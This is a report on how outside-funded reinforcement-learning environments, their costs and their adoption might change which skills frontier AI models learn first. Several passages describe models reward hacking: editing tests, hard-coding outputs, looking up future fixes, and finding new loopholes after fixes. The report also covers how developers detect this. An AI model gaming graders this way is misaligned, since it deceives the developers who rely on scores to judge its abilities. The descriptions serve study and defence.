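# How much outside-built training environments change what frontier AI models learn first

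## What training environments are and what leverage means here

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies that build large language models first train them to predict text. They use RL later, in a stage called post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on examples of good solutions. RL took on its current importance in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended RL to many other kinds of work.

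A training environment is the setting in which a model acts during reinforcement learning (RL). It includes the actions the model can take and the files, software or simulated website that respond. Frontier developers build environments themselves and also buy them from outside companies. Suppose a foundation or government wants AI systems to become good at repairing insecure software before they become good at attacking it. It could pay for environments that teach repair and persuade developers to train on them. Nobody has measured the overall effect of doing this, so any estimate has to come from evidence on the separate steps.

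### One training step

*SWE-World* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, represents a bug-fixing task as a software repository, the saved version from which the model starts, a description of the problem, and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Some of those tests fail at the outset. The model receives the description as its prompt, then opens files, runs commands, reads error messages and edits code until it submits its changes, called a patch. One complete attempt is a rollout. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly one in fifty took more than an hour.

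The grader now runs the tests and gives a score of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. The required tests normally include some that failed before the fix and some that already passed and must still pass, so a patch that repairs one function by breaking another scores 0. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, credits this kind of executable, repeatable feedback with making software convenient for RL.

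Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The model might edit the tests, hard-code the expected outputs, or look up a later version of the repository that already contains the fix. Reflection AI strips the later history out of the repository and grades the patch in a separate copy of the environment. A second model then inspects patches that pass, and any that it classes as a hack get no credit for correctness.

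The update compares rollouts with one another. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents, the model attempts the same task several times and each rollout gets an "advantage" relative to its group. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the calculation, which leaving aside a small constant for numerical stability is:

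advantage = (score of this rollout − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the text and commands in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failures less likely, with a limit on how much any one step can change these probabilities. Reflection AI's run repeated this over more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

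If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much it cost to build. A task's usefulness therefore depends on its pass rate, the share of rollouts that succeed, which depends on the model as much as on the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI, report that several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lone success in 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, so the model can still learn from rare successes. One interviewee put the upper limit at around 70%, above which a developer might replace the task with harder ones. As models improve, a funder's environment therefore becomes useful and later stops being useful.

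### Environments, tasks and benchmarks

A task is a prompt that sets an objective inside an environment, together with its grader. For example, a replica of a spreadsheet program is an environment, and "Make a pivot table of revenue by region", with a reference answer to compare against, is a task in it. Barber and Denain note that one such environment might support hundreds of tasks. In coding, an environment more often has just one task, because it is easy to set up another repository. Many mathematics problems need no environment, because the model uses no tools.

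People in the field use "environment" loosely. Li and colleagues follow older RL theory and count the reward function as part of the environment. Counting the grader as part of the task is more useful here, because a funder who wants a particular skill will spend much of its effort on prompts and graders, possibly inside an environment somebody else has already built.

A benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure and compare models without changing their weights. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training software agents, follows the usual distinction by classing SWE-bench, a collection of real repository bugs, as a benchmark, and SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench as training environments. Both kinds use much the same machinery. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, says that making a good evaluation is most of the work of building an RL environment, because the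 scoring rubric becomes the reward and the test cases become the training tasks. Developers can also keep successful rollouts as examples for fine-tuning, and a seller may never find out which of these three uses its customer chose.

Careful developers keep evaluation tasks out of training, because a test that the model has practised on no longer measures much. This limits how directly anyone can steer training by publishing a benchmark. Reflection AI, for example, compared the text of new training samples with that of its evaluation tasks and removed close matches, using a stricter similarity threshold than it used for duplicates within the training data. A benchmark can still influence training indirectly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that metrics speed up progress partly because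 they allow automated learning and partly because developers adopt them as targets. A developer that wants a better score will presumably make or buy other tasks that resemble the test.

### Who chooses the skill

Outside-built environments are those made by anyone other than the developer that trains on them. This report groups them as developer-ordered, externally funded or open.

In most of what people call the environment market, AI developers decide what their models should learn and pay vendors to build the tasks. Some vendors are startups that only build environments, and others, such as Mercor and Surge, are older data companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected growth in tasks built on office software for that reason. A developer that replaces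 its own engineers with a vendor's, but keeps the same list of skills, gets much the same model. A large vendor market is therefore evidence of what developers want and how much work they contract out, but it does not by itself show that outsiders influence what models learn.

Some vendors propose skills themselves, although the AI company still decides whether to buy the tasks. BlueDot encourages people to build a small batch of safety-relevant tasks, pitch it to an AI company, and sell the company perhaps a hundred more if it likes them. Proposing a skill this way counts as steering only if the company would not have thought of it anyway.

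An externally funded environment is one for which a third party pays and chooses the skill to be trained. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes ways governments could pay for helpful capabilities, including grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. Funders have more of a record in evaluation. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations invited new benchmarks for AI agents on capabilities relevant to global catastrophic risk. The foundation chose the subject, but the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities rather than train them.

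Open environments are free for anyone to use. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) describes SWE-Gym, a well-known example, as the first publicly available executable environment for real software engineering tasks, made up of complete Python repositories with their dependencies, unit tests and realistic bug descriptions. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, offers bounties for new ones. Open environments are also used in serious training efforts. Reflection AI included SWE-Gym and six other open collections in its initial pool of software tasks, alongside vendor tasks and its own. People who release an open environment choose which skill it trains but have no say over who trains on it or how heavily.

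The kinds can overlap. If a foundation pays for an environment and then gives it away, the environment still counts as externally funded because the foundation chose the skill it trains.

### Capability profiles and three example skills

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as performing one or more actions needed to solve some subset of the tasks in an environment. Examples would be reading an error message correctly and finding the file that a bug report refers to. "Skill" here means a somewhat larger unit, a kind of work that somebody would want done. A model's capability profile is how good it is at each of many skills, and so which skills it acquires before others.

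Funders are interested in the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Forethought argues that when AI is progressing quickly, even a small speed-up could matter if it brings a risk-reducing capability ahead of the risk-generating one it counters. Influencing the order in which technologies arrive is called differential technological development. Based on this idea, a working definition of a safety-relevant skill is one whose earlier arrival, relative to AI capabilities in general, would help people prevent or manage serious harm. The comparison with capabilities in general matters because general ability can be described as safety-relevant, which BlueDot warns against. BlueDot contrasts better Python coding, which is useful for nearly everything, with better use of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models.

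Three examples recur in what follows.

*Patching software vulnerabilities.* The model gets a program with a security flaw and must remove it without breaking the program. This is close to the failing-test task above. A grader can run a known attack against the patched program, then the ordinary tests. The hard question is how much a model that has learned to locate flaws has also learned about exploiting them.

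*Assisting alignment research* means helping to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some of this work, such as reproducing a published analysis of a small model's internals, has checkable answers, but some does not. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls conceptual research a hard case because people are poor judges of whether a clarification really clarifies anything, and training on their approval could produce persuasive answers instead of true ones.

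*Forecasting or policy analysis.* Forecasts can be graded by checking whether the events happened. When a model practises on past events, its training text may already contain the outcomes, so Forethought suggests using models with strict historical cut-offs. Policy analysis also aims to help decision-makers see what is coming and what they could do about it, but it has no comparable set of correct answers to grade against. A funder may therefore be able to build training environments for forecasting but only approximate them for policy analysis.

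### Leverage

In this report, leverage is the difference between a model's capability profile with the outside funding and the one it would have had without it. It is easiest to think of leverage as how much earlier the model reaches a useful level of the chosen skill, weighed against the resulting changes in its other capabilities.

Charity evaluators have worked on the same problem for years. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "leverage" for a charity's influence on how other funders spend their money, and "funging", from fungibility, for the crowding out of money that would have come from elsewhere. This report uses "leverage" for the net effect, after any crowding out. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on estimated cost-effectiveness, checked for crowding out by looking at mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded,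 and found that other funders had picked up some of them. Funders of environments could likewise follow up on the projects they turned down to get some idea of what happens without their funding.

In another post, GiveWell works through a $10 million grant for a vaccine programme that a government would otherwise have paid for. Because the vaccinations would have happened anyway, the grant in effect funds whatever the government does with the money it saved, which is probably less valuable. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If a developer was about to order vulnerability-patching tasks and a foundation gives it a set, the foundation has in effect paid for the next item on the developer's list, which could be a skill the foundation would never have chosen.

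Leverage of this kind depends on four links.

An outside-built environment has leverage only if a developer first adopts it. The developer has to obtain the environment, accept its quality and use it to train a model that matters, with enough weight in the mix of tasks to have an effect.

The next factor is the effect of training, meaning how much better the model becomes at the skill itself. Improvement on the funded tasks is weak evidence for this, because a model can get better at working on a particular set of repositories, or at satisfying a particular grader, without becoming much better at securing software that people use.

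Replacement delay is the time until the developer would have had an equivalent environment from another source, whether its own staff, a vendor or an AI system that writes environments. It limits how long the funded advantage lasts. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes how it can shrink: market forces may fill the best opportunities early, companies may invest less once someone else has done the work, and automation may later make the same work very cheap to repeat. Forethought thinks a short-lived advantage can still be valuable if it comes at a critical moment, and that some early gains may compound.

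The last link is spillover, the gain in other skills, including hazardous ones, that training on the chosen skill causes. If patching tasks improve attack and defence equally, the model becomes more capable, but the order in which it learns the two does not change. Forethought makes a similar distinction about AI progress as a whole. Tools for automated negotiation look peripheral to that progress, whereas automating research in one field may help automate research in others. If faster progress is itself a risk, an estimate should count that acceleration as a drawback.

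Higher adoption is likely to come with a shorter replacement delay. A developer will gladly train on a skill that customers will pay for, but for the same reason it would soon have done so anyway. The delay may be long for a skill that few customers want, but the developer then has less reason to spend computing time on it, even when the environment is free.

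## What developers spend on environments and on the compute that uses them

AI developers spend far more on computing power than on environments. Reporters and investors have estimated that one large developer spends between tens of millions of dollars and about a billion a year on environments. Compute for research and training costs such a developer more than $10 billion a year. A funder with $10 million could buy a fair number of tasks at current prices, but the developer would still have to pay to train on them, possibly more than the funder paid for the tasks.

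### Purchases from vendors

The technology news site The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments during the following year. This is the largest figure in circulation, but it refers to planned spending and remains unconfirmed.

*RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), a market analysis published in January by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a much lower number. Wing VC believes Anthropic is the largest single buyer and estimates that it was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. The firm expected that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If it started at $50 million, it would reach $150 million to $250 million, at most a quarter of the $1 billion Anthropic reportedly discussed spending. Part of the gap may be due to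 scope, since Wing VC counted 2025 contracts with those two kinds of vendor, while the $1 billion was for a later period and perhaps for every kind of environment. Wing VC doesn't explain how it made its estimate, so it is best treated as no more than an informed guess.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with spending either $50 million or $500 million on environments. The company filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives its revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion and its operating loss as $693 million. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. Of that, $8.95 billion went to compute, which leaves roughly $8 billion for everything else, from salaries to marketing.

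The sellers' revenue is better documented. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% ($560 million) came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

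This is good evidence of what developers pay Mercor, but it covers much more than environments. Mercor's main business is organising lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to assess and improve model answers. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a startup that designs environments. The documents, as reported, do not separate environments from the rest. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. On the half-year figure, that would be about $410 million. A funder who hired the same experts directly would avoid Mercor's margin but would still pay most of the price.

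Later figures are higher and less certain. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $2 billion in June and $760 million at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, so $3 billion means about $250 million a month at that time, and customers will have paid Mercor much less than $3 billion over 2026 as a whole. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. But investors were paying for more than sales to AI developers. Mercor wants to sell testing and training of AI agents to ordinary businesses, and it plans an Asian office to reach Chinese developers, among others, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand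 for AI Training Data Grows*.

One vendor's growth can also exaggerate the growth of the market. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Scale AI had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 from supplying data to AI developers. After Meta absorbed most of Scale, several other developers largely stopped buying from it because they did not want Meta to see what data they requested. Some of Mercor's new revenue is presumably money that used to go to Scale. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, another large supplier, was earning close to $1 billion a year by January 2026. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data made by people, but how much of that goes to environments is unknown.

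### Compute budgets

Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, which they say was projected to reach about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The $1 billion is about 5% of the 2026 projection. The two figures are for different companies, and Barber and Denain acknowledge that Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but they conclude that spending on compute would still far exceed spending on environments.

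OpenAI accounts that leaked after the end of 2025 suggest that the projection is about the right size. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that the company spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the projection, but it includes all research and development expenses, such as staff, whereas the projection is for compute alone in 2026. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 total to Microsoft, one of its suppliers of computing power, which is close to the roughly $9.5 billion of research compute that the projection implies for 2025. Actual spending in 2026 could still differ a good deal from the projection, which was made around the start of the year.

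Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of its own models in the first half of 2026. The estimate takes the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, $8.95 billion, and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between these uses.

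Doubling the half-year figure gives about $12 billion a year. The $1 billion discussed for environments would be around 8% of that, and the $150 million to $250 million derived from Wing VC's estimate would be 1% or 2%. Anthropic spent about $1.2 billion on research compute in the first half of 2025, so this spending grew fivefold in a year. If an outside funder's budget stayed constant over that year, it would have shrunk by four-fifths relative to Anthropic's spending on research compute.

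None of these totals separates RL from other uses of research compute. Research compute also covers training on text, small experiments and staff use of the company's models, and developers divide it very differently. Kourabi and Patel think Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its initial training, although it did more for Gemini 3. But they attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training and larger RL runs on a single older base model. Funded tasks would therefore compete for a pool of compute smaller than $12 billion or $19 billion, and no developer has published how much smaller.

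### Prices of tasks and replicas

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. One founder of an environment company had heard of $20,000 for especially complex software engineering tasks but said this was rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at one of the newer model developers had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract would pay for 400 tasks.

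Kourabi and Patel report that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop and train ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. At that price, three hundred replicas would have cost $6 million, so the simulated websites used for a major product may have cost less than a large philanthropic grant. A faithful replica of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack costs more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000. The difference partly reflects quality. A researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that many replicas are buggy websites built with AI coding tools and are useless for training.

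A $300,000 website replica used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, on top of the cost of writing the prompts and graders. Kourabi and Patel describe replicas as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models, so the cost per training run falls if the replica stays useful.

These prices come from a few people in a young market, and they may not last. Exclusive contracts cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Kourabi and Patel suspect that Anthropic has encouraged a large number of vendors partly to drive prices down, and they note that the vendors' investors help subsidise the cost. A funder buying now would benefit from that subsidy, but would pay more if investors withdrew it.

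### How much compute one task uses

The best-known calculation is in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), which Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote for Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering environments. It starts with the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes, in one attempt at a task. An average attempt at a task in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified produced about 20,000 tokens. By August 2025, the training tasks the three were seeing averaged around 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing about fivefold a year. Another year at that rate would bring an attempt to 500,000 tokens.

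To price the tokens they use what xAI charged outside customers for output from its model Grok 4, $15 per million. Their reasoning is that a developer who uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell the same output. They then assume 64 rollouts per task, a group size they take from the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per task in one training run

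Developers reuse tasks in research runs and in later models. If a task is used five times, which the three regard as a conservative estimate, its compute costs $2,400 in total. The same calculation with 100,000 tokens, the typical number when they wrote, gives $96 a run and $480 over five runs. This matches their claim that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient in 2025.

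In an online discussion at about the same time, an AI safety researcher gave a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard software engineering task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's estimate uses 320 rollouts (64 in each of five runs), which is within that range, so the two estimates differ almost entirely in the cost of a rollout. Mechanize's assumptions imply $7.50 per rollout. At the researcher's prices, 320 rollouts would cost $32 to $320 per task.

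Rollout length and token prices account for most of the difference. Developers train on many tasks smaller than the hardest software projects, and models do not always need long chains of reasoning to attempt them, so the average rollout may be far shorter than 500,000 tokens. Customers also pay more for tokens than it costs to run the model, and the researcher thought this markup alone could easily account for a factor of three. The researcher agreed that the gap would be narrower for the hardest software tasks alone.

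Anthropic's finances suggest that the markup has grown since then. In the first half of 2025, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, the company kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. A year later it kept 85 cents. If Anthropic earned that margin on everything it sells, and xAI's margin were similar, output priced at $15 would cost a little over $2 to produce, and Mechanize's $2,400 would fall to about $360.

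Whether to value compute at its selling price or at cost depends on the purpose. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it loses sales when it uses compute itself, and the selling price is a reasonable measure of that loss. For estimating what share of a research budget some tasks would take up, cost is the better measure, because the budgets record cost. Dividing $2,400 by OpenAI's $19 billion therefore overstates the share, since the $2,400 is based on selling prices.

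Reflection AI's four-week training run provides a rough check on the cost of a rollout. At $7.50 each, its 100 million rollouts would have cost $750 million, about three-quarters of what Anthropic was spending each month on all its training, research and internal use in early 2026. A much younger company seems very unlikely to have spent that much on one stage of training. At $0.10 to $1 each, the total is $10 million to $100 million, which is more plausible. Reflection AI's model may be cheaper to run than Grok 4, and its run mixed easy tasks with hard ones, so the check is evidence against $7.50 as an average but doesn't rule it out for demanding tasks. A full accounting would also add the compute for updating the model's weights, since Mechanize's calculation includes only the cost of the text the model generates.

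### Why expensive compute favours expensive tasks

Mechanize did the calculation to argue that task quality is worth paying for. Erdil and colleagues hold that data and compute are complements, so each is worth more when there is enough of the other. A developer about to spend $2,400 on training with a task gains little by saving a few hundred dollars on the task if a model learns less from the cheaper version. Erdil and colleagues therefore expected spending per task to rise with compute per task, and predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task.

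A hypothetical example shows how much this depends on the compute figure. Suppose 50% of $100 tasks and 90% of $1,000 tasks are usable, and the developer discovers the unusable ones only after training on them.

| Compute per task | Total cost per usable task, buying at $100 | Total cost per usable task, buying at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $400 | $1,222 |
| $2,400 | $5,000 | $3,778 |

With these numbers, the more expensive task is the better buy once compute costs more than about $1,000, which is the top of the lower estimate and well below Mechanize's. In practice, a developer can test a task with a few rollouts and drop it if every attempt fails, so it wouldn't spend the full compute on every bad task. A task that invites reward hacking is harder to catch because its pass rate can look normal. If the developer misses the problem, it pays for training that makes its model worse.

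Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells the carefully engineered tasks that the argument favours, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs building them. The reasoning is still sound within limits, but the inputs that matter most (long rollouts, output valued at the full selling price) all favour expensive tasks. The prediction has also been only moderately accurate. Some months into the year the forecast covered, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual ceiling at $2,000.

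Good tasks are slow to produce, which may keep spending on environments lower than their complementarity with compute would imply. Developers can buy more compute from an established industry, but one environment founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Kourabi and Patel say nearly all the specialised companies have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. The researcher behind the lower compute estimate expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute for this reason, and would not have been surprised by a wider gap.

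Because environments and compute are complements, a developer that receives a free environment still has to pay for the compute to train on it. A funder who donates a $1,000 task covers 29% of the combined cost if training on it uses $2,400 of compute, and 91% if training uses $100. The more compute a skill needs, the less the gift can influence the developer's decision to train it.

### What $10 million buys

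Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on tasks, not counting its staff costs or any software replicas. That buys 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or 50,000 at $200 each. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task, a developer that trained on all of them would spend $12 million to $120 million on compute, or 1.2 to 12 times the grant. Other assumptions about compute give very different totals.

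| Compute per task | 5,000 tasks at $2,000 | 50,000 tasks at $200 | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (bottom of the lower estimate) | $50,000 | $500,000 | 0.003% or less |
| $360 (Mechanize's tokens, valued at cost) | $1.8 million | $18 million | 0.01% to 0.09% |
| $1,000 (top of the lower estimate) | $5 million | $50 million | 0.03% to 0.26% |
| $2,400 (Mechanize) | $12 million | $120 million | 0.06% to 0.63% |

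The $120 million entry is the least believable because it assumes tasks that cost $200 to build but use half a million tokens per attempt. Elaborate tasks probably go with long rollouts and simple tasks with short ones. For 5,000 elaborate tasks, Mechanize's assumptions give $12 million if tokens are valued at their selling price, or $1.8 million if they are valued at cost. For 50,000 simple tasks, 320 rollouts each at $0.10 to $1 per rollout give $1.6 million to $16 million. Both pairings suggest that the grant would direct compute worth between about a sixth of the grant and a little more than one and a half times it.

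These estimates hold only if the developer uses every task as often as Mechanize supposes. The five uses would also span several training runs, perhaps over more than a year, so the share of any one year's budget would be lower than the table shows. Safety-relevant tasks may also cost more than average. A realistic vulnerability-patching task needs a program with a real flaw, a working attack and somebody who understands both. At $20,000 per task, a price few tasks reach, the grant would buy only 500.

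The purchase looks much bigger when measured in tasks than in dollars. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. The foundation's $10 million would buy between a fifth of that number and twice that number. Task counts don't measure difficulty or quality, but a set of this size would add substantially to the training material for most single skills.

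### Compute comes from other uses

Donated tasks do not come with the compute needed to train on them. Anthropic books most of its capacity in multi-year deals well ahead of delivery, and Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". By the outlet's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of future capacity, and a few million dollars' worth of new tasks will not change those plans. The compute for donated tasks has to come from other training tasks, research experiments or serving customers.

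The funder's contribution is therefore the benefit of training on the new tasks minus the benefit of whatever the developer would have done with the same compute. If patching tasks displace $5 million of ordinary bug-fixing tasks, the model should get better at patching and may end up slightly worse at fixing bugs. The loss is small when the developer has more compute than its good tasks can use. Barber and Denain think that putting more compute into RL without diverse, high-quality tasks risks wasting much of it, and a good outside set would then displace training that was achieving little. A developer with a long queue of good tasks gives up more by accepting an outside set, so it has a stronger reason to refuse.

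The shares of compute in the last column of the table also aren't shares of influence, so 0.06% of the compute need not produce 0.06% of the change in the model. Compute measures how much text the model generated more than how much it learned. A task with 500,000-token rollouts uses 25 times as much compute as one with 20,000-token rollouts, yet each supplies one group of scores to compare. Tasks that the model always fails or always passes use compute but teach it nothing. The developer may also reuse what the tasks produce. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI keeps the records of earlier runs on its website replicas and feeds them into other stages of training, where their influence does not appear as RL compute.

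The developer's existing tasks matter more than any of this. Adding 5,000 bug-fixing tasks to a collection the size of DeepSeek's enlarges it by a fifth, and many will resemble tasks the model has already practised. If the developer has only 100 tasks on patching security flaws, adding 5,000 more makes that collection 51 times as large. Each purchase would cost the funder $10 million, and both would use the same compute if their rollouts were of similar length, but the patching tasks could change what the model can do far more.

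## How an outside environment gets into a frontier training run

The 5,000 patching tasks that $10 million could buy would have no effect until a developer trained on them. Someone at the developer first has to hear about the tasks, try a few, check the graders and take the rest. The developer then has to add the tasks to the next model's training mix, where they drop out as the model masters them. The chance that the developer will train on the tasks depends partly on whether they arrive through a sale, an open release, a public benchmark or a partnership with a software company.

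### Selling to a developer

BlueDot suggests a sales route for newcomers in which the customer checks the first paid set of tasks and orders more if they are good. It thinks two people working full-time could finish an initial batch in a month. This is advice rather than a record of actual sales.

Developers most readily buy environments that are tedious to build. Kourabi and Patel explain that computer-use environments take a lot of rote software engineering, such as copying existing websites, which is slow work for an AI developer's own staff. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, gives copies of Salesforce and Excel as examples of what developers buy from startups such as Fleet. Barber and Denain, however, mention AI research as a field where developers have a reason to build in-house because they already have the expertise. If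 this pattern holds, alignment research tasks would be harder to sell than patching tasks, which need many working copies of vulnerable programs.

Some vendors also offer ready-made environments. Scale AI's catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, lists environments and datasets that developers can license and receive within weeks, with custom additions on request. The company says it selects tasks on which the best current models still fail. One entry is a set of penetration-testing tasks, in which a model attacks a computer system to find its weaknesses. Scale AI markets these for measuring offensive ability before a model's release and offers them only to "qualified organizations". A funder could place defensive tasks in a catalogue like this, where developers would find them through a supplier they already use.

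### Open release

Anyone can publish an environment on Prime Intellect's Environments Hub. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025), a talk by one of the company's researchers, describes the hub as a package registry. Each environment is a small Python project with a version number and a list of the software it needs. Prime Intellect's training program can install it by name and start a run. Hundreds of people have contributed to the hub, and Prime Intellect's staff review a subset of the environments by hand.

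Users of the hub seem to prefer examples they can adapt. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Brown says the most popular environments tend to be those in the documentation, including one based on the word game Wordle. People have made the most variants of WikiSearch, in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, because they can replace the Wikipedia pages with their own documents.

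A developer that uses an openly released environment doesn't have to negotiate or pay for it, but still has to get it running properly. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model for the company General Reasoning on 147 environments, most of which they built themselves. The rest came from open collections, and nearly all of those had problems, including reward hacking, incomplete task descriptions and missing reference solutions. Fixing them took "significant work". A large developer that runs into the same problems may decide that its own engineers could build something better in the same time.

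General Reasoning added many of the open environments to the same run partway through training, as their makers released them. So a small developer, at least, can use a new environment without waiting to train its next model.

### Publishing a benchmark

Companies already buy and sell training tasks that resemble benchmarks. Scale AI's catalogue includes tasks meant to raise scores on RLI, Scale's own benchmark of freelance work. Barber and Denain report that some of Prime Intellect's bounties are for environments based on prominent benchmarks. If a foundation published a respected test of vulnerability patching, vendors and developers might therefore pay for similar training tasks themselves.

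That would happen only if developers noticed the test and wanted to do well on it. BlueDot advises benchmark builders to make the test quick to run and to offer to help companies run it and interpret the results.

Benchmarks also provide the clearest record of philanthropic money reaching frontier models. Open Philanthropy says that several benchmarks from its 2023 call for proposals have been used to test models before release. Its examples include Cybench, a set of security challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology. The British and American AI safety institutes used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But these were government tests for potentially dangerous abilities and are not evidence that either developer trained on similar tasks. A company also has less reason to advertise a high score on hacking than a high score on repairing software.

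### Working with a software company

A software company knows its own product's interface and edge cases better than a vendor that builds a copy. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling on biology workflows and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think the software companies probably help build environments or tasks, though they don't know the terms.

Cursor develops both a code editor and an AI model, Composer. Prime Intellect's Johannes Hagemann said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that Cursor trained Composer with the editor itself as the environment, so the model practised with the same tools it would later use for customers.

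A funder interested in patching might pay a maker of code-scanning software to open its product to training in a similar way. This depends on the company's willingness, though. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent and has blocked most AI agents from its site.

### Checking the grader

Barber and Denain's interviewees stressed resistance to reward hacking more than any other quality. One researcher called it the minimum, and a founder said that checking for it "takes many many iterations".

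The easiest checks need no training: a reference solution should earn the reward, and an agent that does nothing should not. *LegoEnv*, a 2026 paper on assembling environments from reusable parts, reports that its environments passed both checks. Zarov and colleagues recommend also trying empty answers and giving the same answer to every task, both of which should score about zero. They corrected 16 environments in which a constant or trivial answer earned much of the score. If a model never passes a task, a person who hasn't seen the solution can attempt it to find out whether the task is hard or impossible.

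Brown told Sequoia Capital that an idea for an environment goes through "a lot of vetting" before it reaches a frontier developer's main training run. People in the business use small or medium-sized runs on a single environment to look for flaws. Such a run is a tougher check than reading the code, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including exploits that a reviewer would miss.

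Some flaws survive this process. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training and every one to three days during it, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. In 60 of those repositories, the model could see some form of the reference answer, and 34 had grading errors or broken tasks. After they closed one loophole, the model often found another. General Reasoning built most of the 147 environments itself, so these mistakes are not limited to outside developers.

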